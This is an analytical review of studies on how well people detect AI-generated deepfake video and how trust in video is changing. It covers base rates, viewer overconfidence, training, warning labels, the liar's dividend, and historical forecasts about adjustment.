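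Fakes made with older methods aren't always easy to spot. Viewers caught 97 per cent of the clips made with one older face-animation method but only 42 per cent of those made with one face-swapping method, below their average on DF26.

The test leaves out most of what people rely on to judge video in ordinary life. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, captions or logos. Viewers didn't know who had posted a clip or what the speaker was supposed to be saying. They could replay each clip up to ten times, which few people do while scrolling. The commercial clips date from March 2026, and clips from newer generators may well be harder to detect.

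Sound would probably have helped a little. In *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), people shown 30 videos with sound were 55.9 per cent accurate, compared with 50.7 per cent for those shown them without sound.

### What a verdict is worth

When a clip looks fake to a viewer, the probability that it is fake depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the clips she sees. She can't work out that probability from the share of fakes people catch alone. The table applies the DF26 rates to 1,000 clips.

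| Fakes among 1,000 clips | Fakes caught | Real clips wrongly called fake | Clips judged fake that are fake | Clips judged real that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 5 | 238 | 2% | 99.4% |
| 100 (10%) | 53 | 216 | 20% | 93.5% |
| 500 (50%) | 263 | 120 | 69% | 62% |

In the first row, the viewer calls 243 clips fake and is right about five of them. She is no worse at telling fake clips from real ones than in the last row, but there are so many real clips that the 24 per cent she wrongly calls fake far outnumber the fakes she catches.

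If all mistakes are equally bad, she would do better in the first two rows to believe everything. With 10 per cent fakes, she would then make 100 mistakes, compared with 263 if she trusted her own judgement. Her judgement helps only when fakes make up between about 31 and 62 per cent of what she sees. Above that range, she would do better to believe nothing.

She could also keep the same discernment and move her threshold. In the bell-curve picture, the threshold that minimises mistakes is c = ln(real clips ÷ fake clips) ÷ d′. If 10 per cent of clips are fake and d′ is 0.77, the threshold is about 2.85, which is so far towards "real" that she would catch fewer than one fake in a hundred. If half the clips are fake, it is 0. Calibrated trust can therefore look like gullibility where fakes are rare and like cynicism where they are common. Some mistakes also do more harm than others, so someone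 who gets a video of her boss asking for an urgent transfer should doubt it on much weaker grounds than she would a video of a cat.

The source of a clip can matter far more than how it looks. At the DF26 rates, people call 52.6 per cent of fakes fake and 24 per cent of real clips fake, so when a clip looks fake to a viewer, the odds that it is fake are about 2.2 times what they were before she watched it. If one in every hundred of a broadcaster's clips is fake and half of an anonymous account's clips are (both figures are made up), the odds of a fake are 99 times higher at the account. A clip from the account that looks real is still fake 38 per cent of the time, while a clip from the broadcaster that looks fake is fake only 2 per cent of the time. American courts similarly began to rely on a witness to vouch for a photograph in the 1880s.

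### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Misjudging footage of disasters and wars could do the most harm. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, had nine generators continue the first frames of 1,830 real crisis clips. Twenty students, trained on the labels and the viewing software, judged nearly 2,700 clips each. They labelled 60.3 per cent of the fakes and 22.8 per cent of the real clips as generated, and answered "uncertain" about one time in twenty. The share of fakes they caught ranged from 40.7 per cent for the generator Seedance 2.0 to 75.8 per cent for OmniWeaving.

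Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, compared three ways of making fake video. They showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video. Viewers correctly identified as fake 79 per cent of the clips generated from a still image, 49 per cent of those that extended a real video beyond its frame, and 43 per cent of those made from a text description alone. They correctly identified 64 per cent of the real clips as real.

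The first of those results is hard to reconcile with DF26, where clips generated from a still image were among the hardest to detect. Both studies made such clips with Lightricks models, but Shykula and colleagues used a later one, which was presumably better. People talking to a camera may also be easier to fake than the film, history and nature scenes in the earlier test.

In the largest of the recent video tests, *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 18 silent clips of everyday scenes to each of 973 American adults in November 2025. Half were generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and the other half were real footage on matching topics. People were right 62.5 per cent of the time.

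| Study | Viewers | Share of clips that were fake | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues, DF26 clips | About 118 | 50% | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | 90% | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 50% | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 50% | 61.5% | 36.6% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Cooke and colleagues, all media | 1,276 | About 50% | 38.8% | 35.4% | 0.09 | 0.33 |

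Xue and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each person and averaged them. The other values come from pooled percentages, which tend to make d′ a little too small when people use very different thresholds. Among the 20 students who judged crisis footage, one caught 18.8 per cent of the fakes and another 87.5 per cent, so the d′ of 1.01 probably understates how well a typical student could tell fake footage from real. The last row mixes images and sound recordings with video, and its fakes are older.

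### Why the biases differ

Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that their viewers were consistently biased towards assuming that clips were synthetic. Overall, though, viewers answered "AI" about 46 per cent of the time when half the clips were AI, which is a slight leaning the other way. They did lean towards "AI" for nature clips, recognising only 48 per cent of the real ones. The real clips were stock and archive footage, and a polished shot of a mountain lake may look AI-generated. Someone who read only the paper's conclusion would think that the public had become too suspicious, though DF26 on its own would suggest that it is too trusting.

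The quality of the fakes explains part of the difference in c, as it did within DF26, but people's expectations probably explain more. In the three tests where half the clips were fake, viewers called 45 to 49 per cent of all clips fake (counting all 30 clips in the DF26 sessions). In the crisis-footage test, nine in ten clips were fake, yet the students called only about 56 per cent of all clips fake. People taking these tests seem to assume a roughly even mix of real and fake clips and answer accordingly. If so, their bias partly reflects a guess about the test's design, and we can't assume the same bias in a feed with a different mix.

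Cooke and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern. About half of their items were synthetic, but participants judged only 37 per cent of all items to be synthetic. Cooke and colleagues designed the survey to resemble browsing a news feed, so participants may have been more trusting out of habit.

Asking viewers whether a video has been altered can also create doubt. In an experiment described in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers of an unaltered video said, when asked, that it had been digitally altered. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), the eye movements of 40 people depended on whether they believed a clip was real, but not on whether it was. What people have just watched may matter too, since viewers in *Seeing Is Not Believing* doubted real clips more after seeing clips labelled as AI-generated.

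Each of these values of c is specific to the clips used and the way the question was asked, so none measures the public's general bias.

### Overconfidence

In Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans*, a survey of 1,000 adults from November 2025, 71 per cent were at least "somewhat confident" that they could recognise AI video, and 11 per cent were completely confident. In a 2026 YouGov poll for the fact-checking charity Full Fact, only 3 per cent of Britons found it very easy to tell whether a video online was genuine, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). The two results may be compatible, because "very easy" is a higher bar than "somewhat confident".

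Xue and colleagues could compare confidence with performance, and they separated three ways of being overconfident:

- Overestimation is expecting a better score than one gets. On average there was none, since people expected 61.9 per cent and got 62.5.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among other people. The average person claimed to be better than about 63 in 100 American adults, which was 12.8 points above their actual rank in the sample.
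- Overprecision is being too sure of particular answers. People's average certainty was 63.7 per cent, only about a point above their accuracy.

Those averages combine large errors in both directions, because people's expectations barely varied with how well they did. The worst quarter of viewers expected to get 59 per cent right and got 45, while the best quarter expected 64 and got 82.

Some of this pattern is due to luck, however. Each person judged only 18 clips, so even the scores of people with identical ability would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was about 14, so chance could account for up to two-thirds of the variance. Many people in the bottom quarter were probably unlucky as well as unskilled, and would have seemed less overconfident on a longer test.

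Overprecision, or being surer than one's accuracy warrants, had the most consistent link with sharing. People who showed more of it said they were more likely to send the clips to family or friends, even after the researchers controlled for the other two kinds of overconfidence. They were more willing to share clips they thought were real and less willing to share clips they thought were AI-generated. This makes sense if people mostly pass on what they believe, but the study can't show that certainty causes sharing. Participants also had to judge each clip's origin just before saying whether they would share it, which people rarely do on their phones.

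People who rated their own AI literacy highly performed better, but they also overestimated their performance by more. Older people performed worse than younger people, but their estimates of their own performance weren't correspondingly lower.

### How common are fakes?

The base-rate table is of practical use only to people who know which row applies to them, and nobody knows that for sure. The figure most likely to mislead comes from Full Fact. On 5 October 2026, the charity reported in *What's the harm?* that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it fact checks.

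That share doesn't measure how common fakes are in anyone's feed, because fact-checkers pick out claims that look doubtful and might do harm, and have no reason to check a genuine holiday video. If, for illustration, a synthetic fake were 50 times as likely as an ordinary post to be checked, a quarter of the checks would correspond to fewer than one post in a hundred. The real ratio is unknown, and a different guess would give a very different answer. The count also covers more than video, and it gives a clip with a thousand views the same weight as one with ten million. The share can rise because there are more fakes or because fact-checkers have become more interested in them.

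An earlier study, Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, has the same limitation. It describes its 112 pieces of AI misinformation, from January 2025 to March 2026, as a snapshot, not an exhaustive sample, so it shows what kinds of fakes circulate but not how many there are. The analysts thought that 46 of the 112 pieces could contribute to real harm and that the other 66 had little or no such potential.

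Random samples are better, and Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* uses them. The fact-checking organisation sampled posts on matters of public interest, giving more weight to those that more people saw. It found AI-generated content in 24 per cent of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19 per cent of those on YouTube, and more than 83 per cent of these posts had no label. These are shares of misleading posts, not of all posts. If one TikTok post in ten were misleading, for example, misleading AI posts would make up 2.4 per cent of the total. According to Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), the organisation had asked the platforms for random samples under European law, but only LinkedIn supplied one.

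Other counts cover all AI content, whether or not it misleads anyone, and their results vary widely. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined the top 30 search results in Spain, Germany and Poland and found synthetic imagery in about 25 per cent of them on TikTok but only about 4.9 per cent on Instagram. Most of it looked photographic. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* counted 294 low-quality AI videos, or "slop", among the first 500 that TikTok showed a new account. That is 59 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for a new account on YouTube Shorts. Kapwing, which sells video tools, tested one account on each service, before TikTok had tailored the feed to a user's tastes. When Kapwing looked at particular topics, slop made up only 1.3 per cent of fashion videos and 1.6 per cent of fitness videos, according to Net Influencer's *AI slop accounts for 59 percent of TikToks shown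 to new users*.

If the DF26 rates applied, a fashion fan who thought a clip looked fake would be right about 3 per cent of the time, and the owner of the new account about 76 per cent of the time. The rates wouldn't apply exactly, because a lot of slop is easier to recognise than a well-made clip of a politician at a lectern. But two people using the same app could reasonably differ that much in how far they trust their suspicions.

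Even an accurate base rate of synthetic video would leave out a good deal of deception. According to Gulf Today, Full Fact also warned that people mislead others with genuine information more often than with outright fabrications. If someone posts real footage of a flood from five years ago as today's news, a viewer who can always tell synthetic video from real would correctly call the footage real.

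## How fast trust in video is changing

A single round of tests can't show how quickly people are adjusting to synthetic video. Adjustment in the useful sense is recalibration, in which a population comes to believe footage about as often as it turns out to be genuine. Three different changes can look like recalibration from outside:

- better discernment, where people catch more fakes without rejecting more real clips
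- more general doubt, where people believe less of everything, including genuine footage
- a shift from the image to its source, where people care less about how a clip looks and more about who it came from

People could go through one of these changes without the others. More doubt is an improvement only for people who were too trusting, and people who rarely see a fake probably weren't too trusting.

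### The same forty clips twice

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, tested whether corrections help people spot deepfakes. They had 110 people judge 40 videos with sound, half of them fake, and told them after each answer whether the clip was real. The participants then judged the same 40 clips again in a new order. Everyone did this first with clips from the FakeAVCeleb collection and then with clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC).

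In the second round, people judged 68.0 per cent of the FakeAVCeleb clips correctly, up from 63.3, and 68.2 per cent of the DFDC clips, up from 59.5. They improved by catching more fakes, 61 per cent in both collections, up from 51 per cent in FakeAVCeleb and 47 per cent in DFDC. In every round they wrongly called roughly a quarter of the real clips fake. Calculated from these averages, d′, the measure of discernment, rose from 0.72 to 0.95 for FakeAVCeleb and from 0.51 to 0.96 for DFDC.

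Remembering a few answers would produce the same gain, even if people had learned nothing about deepfakes. Someone who remembered the answers to five of the 40 FakeAVCeleb clips, and judged the other 35 as well as before, would go from 63.3 to 67.9 per cent.

Memory alone doesn't fully explain the results, though. Viewers who remembered some answers at random would have made fewer mistakes about real clips as well as fake ones, but these viewers made fewer mistakes only about the fakes. They may have had a better memory for the fakes that had fooled them than for the real clips they had doubted. Or they may have remembered some answers and also become more inclined to say "fake". Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that testing the viewers on new clips would have helped to separate these possibilities.

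People started on the DFDC clips after a full set of corrections on FakeAVCeleb, and at first they got only 59.5 per cent right. That score is no sign of a general skill at spotting fakes, but the DFDC clips may have been harder.

People didn't retain the corrections very well either. In the second round, they misjudged about one in five of the clips they had judged correctly in the first, even though the website had confirmed their answers. Forty instant corrections in a row is also far more help than anyone gets while scrolling, where a viewer may never find out that a clip was fake.

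### Training that carries over to new pictures

Short lessons can help people spot AI-generated faces they haven't seen before, at least in still images. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 524 people to one of five image generators and tested them before and after training, with different faces each time. The training, a short video followed by practice questions, pointed out flaws such as mismatched earrings, hair that merges into skin, and an overly polished look. Some people got a general lesson covering all five generators, and others got a shorter one about the generator they would face in the test.

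The table gives the share of correct answers when people judged one face at a time.

| Generator | General lesson, before and after | Lesson on that generator, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
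| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The general lesson made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion faces because they began rejecting more of the real photographs. The same thing happened, less strongly, with StyleGAN3 and GPT-5. For these generators, the general lesson partly just made people more doubtful. The specific lessons didn't have this side effect, but they are hard to use outside an experiment because someone looking at a suspicious picture doesn't know which program might have made it.

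Five months later, 342 of the participants came back. Their accuracy had not fallen significantly in any of 20 comparisons, and they showed a similar pattern on a new set of faces. This is the best evidence here that discernment can improve quickly and last. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the test, though practice can't explain why the specific lesson on Stable Diffusion worked so much better than the general one. The people who returned may also have been more motivated than those who didn't.

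The bigger limitation is that each person was tested only on a generator covered in their lesson, so it is unknown whether the training would help with newer ones. Guo and colleagues expect any fixed list of flaws to go out of date quickly. Newer fakes aren't always harder to spot, since people found the GPT-5 faces easier than the StyleGAN2 ones. For video, Sarfraz and colleagues were still calling for long-term studies of whether exposure or training helps across different generators.

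With instruction, people can get better at telling real video from synthetic within an hour. To find out whether the public is improving from year to year, researchers would have to test similar samples of people on clips typical of each year. Even then, scores could stay flat if people and video generators improved at the same pace.

### Doubt after a few clips

People seem to start doubting video without being taught to. *Seeing Is Not Believing* reports an MIT Media Lab experiment with 100 people in which viewers came to doubt real clips after seeing labelled AI ones. These viewers were also less confident in their judgements and reported feeling less socially connected than a control group that had watched only videos made by people.

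The AI clips hadn't fooled anyone, so just seeing what the technology could do was apparently enough to make these viewers doubt later videos. Those videos were all genuine, so any extra doubt was a mistake. The experiment shows how soon doubt can begin, but not how long it lasts or whether the same people would also have caught more fakes.

A one-line warning can have a similar effect. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports an experiment from April 2023 in which Americans watched a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. Before the video, some people read a generic warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", others read that this particular video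 had been flagged as a deepfake, and the rest read no warning.

The table shows how many people judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

In a control group, for whom the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession, the figure was 10.4 per cent.

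The generic warning had no detectable effect on whether people thought the video was a deepfake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt, even when the confession was real. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of his guilt fell by 1.4 points for the deepfake and 0.7 for the real video. The larger fall for the deepfake could reflect some ability to tell the videos apart, but each group had only about 40 people, and the warnings did not have reliably different effects on the two videos. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend not using generic warnings. They also cite earlier studies in which educational warnings failed to help people spot deepfakes, and in one of these the warnings made people distrust real videos too.

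People may fail to spot a deepfake even when they know one is present. In a British experiment described in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024), participants were asked to pick the one deepfake out of five videos, and 21.6 per cent succeeded, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

Experts who talk about fakes in public may unintentionally give generic warnings. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, from October 2026, the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. Viewers who believe this have a reason to doubt everything they see, but the estimate doesn't help them tell which content is fake.

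### Fakes that still work after exposure

Recognising a fake doesn't fully undo its effect. As the table shows, almost half of the people who read that the Carter video was a deepfake still judged him guilty because of it. Some of them didn't believe the warning. But in the first of Clark and Lewandowsky's three experiments, 28 of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to find Carter guilty. In the third, a generated video showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and 15 of the 30 people who accepted that it was a deepfake still believed the confession.

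Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found much the same in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. People read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician of being the driver. A warning reduced the video's effect on judgements of guilt but didn't remove it. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had old fraud convictions and liked publicity. Together, the warning and this information cut the effect by only about half.

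The results may have a less worrying explanation, because both sets of experiments used invented people about whom participants knew little or nothing else. A participant who is asked whether John Carter is guilty may treat the video as part of a story, just as a filmgoer accepts that a character is guilty although the crime never happened. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out.

Results for real politicians are mixed. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker (2024)* used deepfakes of Joe Biden, including one in which he says that "sometimes you have to lie through your teeth to get elected". Labels helped correct viewers' impressions, particularly among those who disliked him. They may have worked by reminding viewers of the great deal they already knew about the president. But Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even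 when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which fact-checks did not repair all the damage to a candidate.

A full explanation may work better than a label. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes created false memories of invented political scandals and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote by up to 20 per cent. Researchers then told participants the truth, and a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories, so the influence of a known fake isn't always permanent. The deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text, so this influence is probably not unique to video.

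### The liar's dividend

If people doubt video more, liars could benefit more from dismissing genuine footage as fake. The law scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend and argued that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some people watched the video and others read a transcript of it. The politician then either made no response or falsely claimed that the story was fake. (The researchers wrote these claims themselves and told participants so at the end.)

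The false claims came in two versions. In one, the politician exploited uncertainty, much as Spain's foreign minister did in 2017 when he dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". In the other, the politician blamed political opponents and encouraged supporters to rally round. The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician compared with saying nothing, in standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues note that political psychologists regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

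| Date and participants | Type of claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021, 2,503 people | Uncertainty | 0.19 | No significant gain |
| February 2021, 2,503 people | Rallying supporters | 0.15 | No significant gain |
| November 2022, 4,432 people | Uncertainty | 0.24 | No significant gain |
| November 2022, 4,432 people | Rallying supporters | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, politicians gained substantially by claiming that a text report was fake. About 44 per cent of readers opposed a politician who kept quiet, compared with 32 to 34 per cent for one who made that claim. Politicians mostly gained nothing by calling a video fake.

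The obvious explanation is that people thought video was hard to fake. Schiff and colleagues add that the claims weren't quite equivalent. A politician who calls a video a deepfake implies that somebody took the trouble to make it, whereas a written story can be false without that effort.

Both experiments came before generators that produce video and sound together, so they can't show how well video resists such claims in 2026. If people trusted video because they believed it was difficult to fake, that protection has probably weakened. The table doesn't clearly show this starting, although one of the claims worked against video in 2022 but not in 2021, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent over the same 21 months. The second experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling ran high, and its participants came from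 a different survey company. Either difference might explain the change. Greater awareness of deepfakes should also have helped the appeal to uncertainty most, but that claim still didn't work against video.

Falsely calling a scandal fake raised support for politicians without consistently lowering belief in the scandal, so it isn't clear that the liar's dividend comes from doubt. The claims also generally left trust in the media unchanged. They worked better than apologising but not clearly better than a plain denial. Some people may have wanted any excuse, including "it's fake", to keep supporting their side.

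A false claim that a video is a deepfake may be more persuasive when it seems to come from someone other than the accused. In Clark and Lewandowsky's 2023 experiment, a warning that wrongly called the real Carter video a deepfake cut the share of people who found him guilty because of the video from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. A false warning had much less effect on the real video of the vegan influencer, where the share fell from 83.3 to 78.9 per cent, but two videos are too few to show why the effects differed.

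Genuine footage can still have consequences. In *its getting harder but not impossible to film verify and preserve* (2026), the human rights organisation WITNESS describes recordings of confrontations and executions that contradicted official statements and forced political and institutional responses.

### From the image to its source

By the 1880s, courts had learned to ask for a witness to vouch for a photograph. There is much less evidence that ordinary viewers are learning to look for similar support before they trust a video.

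Clark and Lewandowsky asked people who had seen a specific warning, and who agreed that the video was a deepfake, how they knew. Most pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, even though they had information about where the clip came from. In the 2023 experiment, 71 per cent did this, while 43 per cent mentioned the warning. In the 2024 experiment, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The two experiments used different videos in different countries, so they don't show a trend.

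In experiments from 2023 in *Is Seeing Believing?*, American viewers found a genuine lecture about viruses less credible when researchers laid a faint copy of the image over the video, though this flaw had no bearing on whether the lecturer was right. The presenter was a stranger in front of a plain background, so viewers had little else to judge by.

People do judge sources they have strong feelings about, but not necessarily well. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted a faked voice recording in which General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes (2026)* found that people who responded generally distrusted the recording, mostly because it clashed with their politics. In its breakdown, distrust of the source accounted for 37 per cent and support for the general or his army for 15.1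 per cent. One reply complained about Gould's "fellow Jewish media friends". The people who thought the recording was fake were right, but many of them would presumably have rejected a genuine one from the same account.

Labels are meant to tell viewers where a clip came from. But labelling some fakes may lead people to assume that everything without a label is genuine, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Spearing and colleagues cite research that found this effect, as well as studies in which labels lowered trust in both true and false content. If the implied truth effect is common, labelling only some fakes could do harm, and Science Feedback found that most misleading AI posts on TikTok and YouTube had no label. Guo and colleagues point out that labels can also get lost when people crop, screenshot or repost a picture.

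Provenance marks attach a record of origin and editing to a file. A valid mark can be evidence that a clip is genuine, but a missing mark proves little while much genuine footage has none. Marks also help only if viewers check them and trust the issuer.

Better labels might prompt people to check videos. *Combating deepfakes* (Zheng, Gui and Ou, 2026) tested the wording and colour of warning labels on 317 social media users in China and asked whether they intended to verify the video. People who intend to check may not do so, but a platform could count how many open a link to the original source.

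To test directly whether viewers are shifting from judging a video by its image to judging it by its source, researchers could show people the same clips under the name of a broadcaster they know and under a stranger's name, with the picture quality deliberately lowered in some copies. If the shift is happening, the name should affect trust more each year and the picture quality should affect it less. Without repeated results from this kind of test, we can't say how fast trust is changing.

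### What people tell pollsters

Surveys can show how fast trust in video is falling only if they repeat the same question over time. A single survey measures trust only at one point in time, even when its headline describes a change.

In September 2026 the Russian news agency АПН reported on a survey by the state pollster VCIOM, under a headline that translates as "46% of Russians have stopped believing video content on the internet" (АПН's *46% россиян перестали верить видеоконтенту в интернете* (2026)). The article refers more broadly to what people see online. "Stopped believing" suggests a recent fall in trust, but that depends on people remembering how trusting they used to be. Without an earlier survey that asked the same question, the 46 per cent could include many who never believed much of what they saw online.

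Worry about altered images was also widespread before the current generators existed. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 90 per cent of Americans said that altered videos and images cause confusion. Repeating that question could show only a small increase, because almost everyone had already said yes. Answers to their own question about whether people had heard of deepfakes did change between 2021 and 2022, but that question measured awareness rather than distrust.

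In the VCIOM survey, 55 per cent of users said they knew they had come across deepfakes, and another 18 per cent thought they might have. Only 28 per cent were willing to cut down on social media and messaging apps. People can sincerely distrust online video and still use these apps, because they may watch clips for fun without believing them or need to message their families. They may also trust videos from relatives without noticing that they are making an exception.

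Cutting down is a poor measure of whether people act on distrust. Better evidence would be people holding back from sharing a shocking clip, looking for a second source, or phoning the boss who had apparently asked for money on video. The experiments suggest that answers about trust can overstate or understate how much people doubt what a video shows. Half of the people who agreed that the vegan influencer's video was fake still believed her confession, while viewers who read the generic warning became less sure of Carter's guilt but no more likely to call the video a deepfake. A pollster could measure behaviour more closely by asking what people did the last time a video surprised them, and repeating the question in the same words a year later.

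## Testing the forecasts against the record

People who forecast the effects of synthetic video often appeal to how the public coped with earlier media. Some expect a quick adjustment, as with film and Photoshop. Others expect lasting damage to trust in recordings, or a shift from trusting images to trusting their publishers. The last two outcomes can overlap, because people might turn to sources they know when they no longer trust recordings.

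### Who predicted what, and when

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the quick-adjustment forecast to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. "I think people are able to adapt quickly," he said, according to Gizmodo's *Altman Says AI’s Effect on Society Could Be Like Photoshop ‘On Steroids’*. He recalled that Photoshop had fooled people for a while, until they "pretty quickly developed an understanding that images might be photoshopped", and said AI would be like that "but on steroids". PetaPixel's *DALL-E Boss Expects AI Will be Like Photoshop on ‘Steroids’* (2023) reports that he was also nervous about the subject and thought viewers needed to know when an image was computer-generated, so he wasn't counting on experience alone.

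Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, had already drawn the same lesson from Photoshop in Techdirt's *Deep Fakes* in January 2019. He called deepfakes "really nothing new" and listed older deceptions, including Will Rogers's impersonation of President Truman, although Rogers died in 1935, ten years before Truman took office. In *How to counter deepfakery in the eye of the digital deceiver* (R Street Institute, 2020), he says Photoshop never became the "death of trust" largely because people "broadly became aware of the technology".

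*Instagram must change quickly as AI content blurs reality, warns Adam Mosseri* reports that on 31 December 2025 Mosseri forecast that people would take "years" to adapt to starting from scepticism instead of belief. He gave no number of years, so nobody could show the forecast to be wrong. He added that once AI can imitate even an unpolished, authentic-looking style, "we'll need to shift our focus to who says something" (quoted by NE Herald). That describes what people will need to do, but they may not do it.

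The philosopher Regina Rini made the fullest case for lasting damage in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). She looked ahead "perhaps five years or ten", to between 2025 and 2030. She worries more about "increasingly savvy" viewers coming to distrust all recordings than about viewers believing fakes. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers.

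Most of the argument for sources comes from two other works. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that people have always depended on the social practices behind recordings, which have dealt with faking before. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) call fears about generative AI and misinformation "overblown", partly because most people get their news from established outlets. Neither work gives a date by which viewers will change their habits.

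### Will people adjust within a few years?

As an argument from history, the quick-adjustment forecast needs four premises:

1. Film and Photoshop badly fooled many people at first.
2. People stopped being fooled within a few years because they saw more films and altered pictures.
3. They learned the kind of skill that synthetic video calls for.
4. People can learn that skill from synthetic video under similar conditions.

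There is no good evidence that film badly fooled many people. No account from 1896 describes a viewer mistaking the train on screen for a real one. Photoshop certainly helped some people deceive others, but nobody seems to have measured how many people it fooled in 1991, or how many it still fooled in 2001.

Without those two numbers, we can't say that exposure stopped people from being fooled (premise 2). Photoshop may have done limited harm for another reason. The philosopher Dominic Lopes, whom Habgood-Coote quotes, thinks we still trust photographs because manipulation is unprofessional in fields such as news and forensics, "and is punished". If he is right, the harm could have stayed limited without the public learning anything. Practice does seem to have taught people to follow film editing, but people who hadn't yet learned were confused rather than deceived.

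Altman's own words undermine the claim that people learned the right skill (premise 3). He describes them learning that images *might* be altered, which is different from learning to tell which ones are. If adjusting only means knowing that fakes exist, most Americans had adjusted to deepfakes before Altman spoke, since nearly all the participants in one large experiment in November 2022 had heard of them. Yet in the 2026 DF26 test, volunteers who knew they were looking for fakes missed nearly half of them.

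### Film-makers want viewers to understand

The conditions for learning (premise 4) differ even more. A director who cuts from a house to a woman in a kitchen wants the audience to understand that she is inside the house, and the scene fails if they don't. Directors therefore have a reason to keep using the cut in the same way, and a viewer who learned it in 1930 could still use that knowledge in 1990.

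If viewers learn to look for a particular flaw, people who make deceptive videos have a reason to remove it, and the tools keep improving anyway. In 2020, Rini could point to blurred edges along the jaw and slightly unusual blinking. Recent generators can avoid leaving a seam around the face, so a viewer who still relies on the 2020 list may even be worse off if she takes a clean jawline as a sign that the clip is real.

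Viewers also get much less feedback on fakes than on film editing. A viewer who misunderstands a cut often finds out within a minute, because the next scene makes no sense, but one who believes a fake video of a flooded street may never learn that it was fake.

The low cost and high volume of synthetic video make the problem worse. Rini told New Philosopher that faking video once took a giant Hollywood studio, but people can now do it free on their phones. Mumler needed a sitter and a glass plate for each ghost photograph. Rini also expects people to flood the public with conflicting false videos of the same event, so that viewers give up trying to work out what happened.

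There are several replies to this contrast between film and synthetic video:

- **Fakers of photographs wanted to deceive people too.** This is true. After the Paris Commune of 1871, for example, the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of its supposed atrocities. Habgood-Coote describes how Appert posed actors, replaced their heads with those of Commune members and pasted the figures on to real streets. In the 1930s a historian still took the montages for real photographs of staged events. But the parallel doesn't help the quick-adjustment forecast, because there is little sign that the public ever learned to spot faked photographs by eye. People learned that such fakes existed, and courts asked for a witness.
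- **Many makers of synthetic video aren't trying to fool anyone.** They make jokes or advertisements, and viewers may soon recognise the usual style of these. That could also mislead viewers, if they come to think that all synthetic video looks like the jokes.
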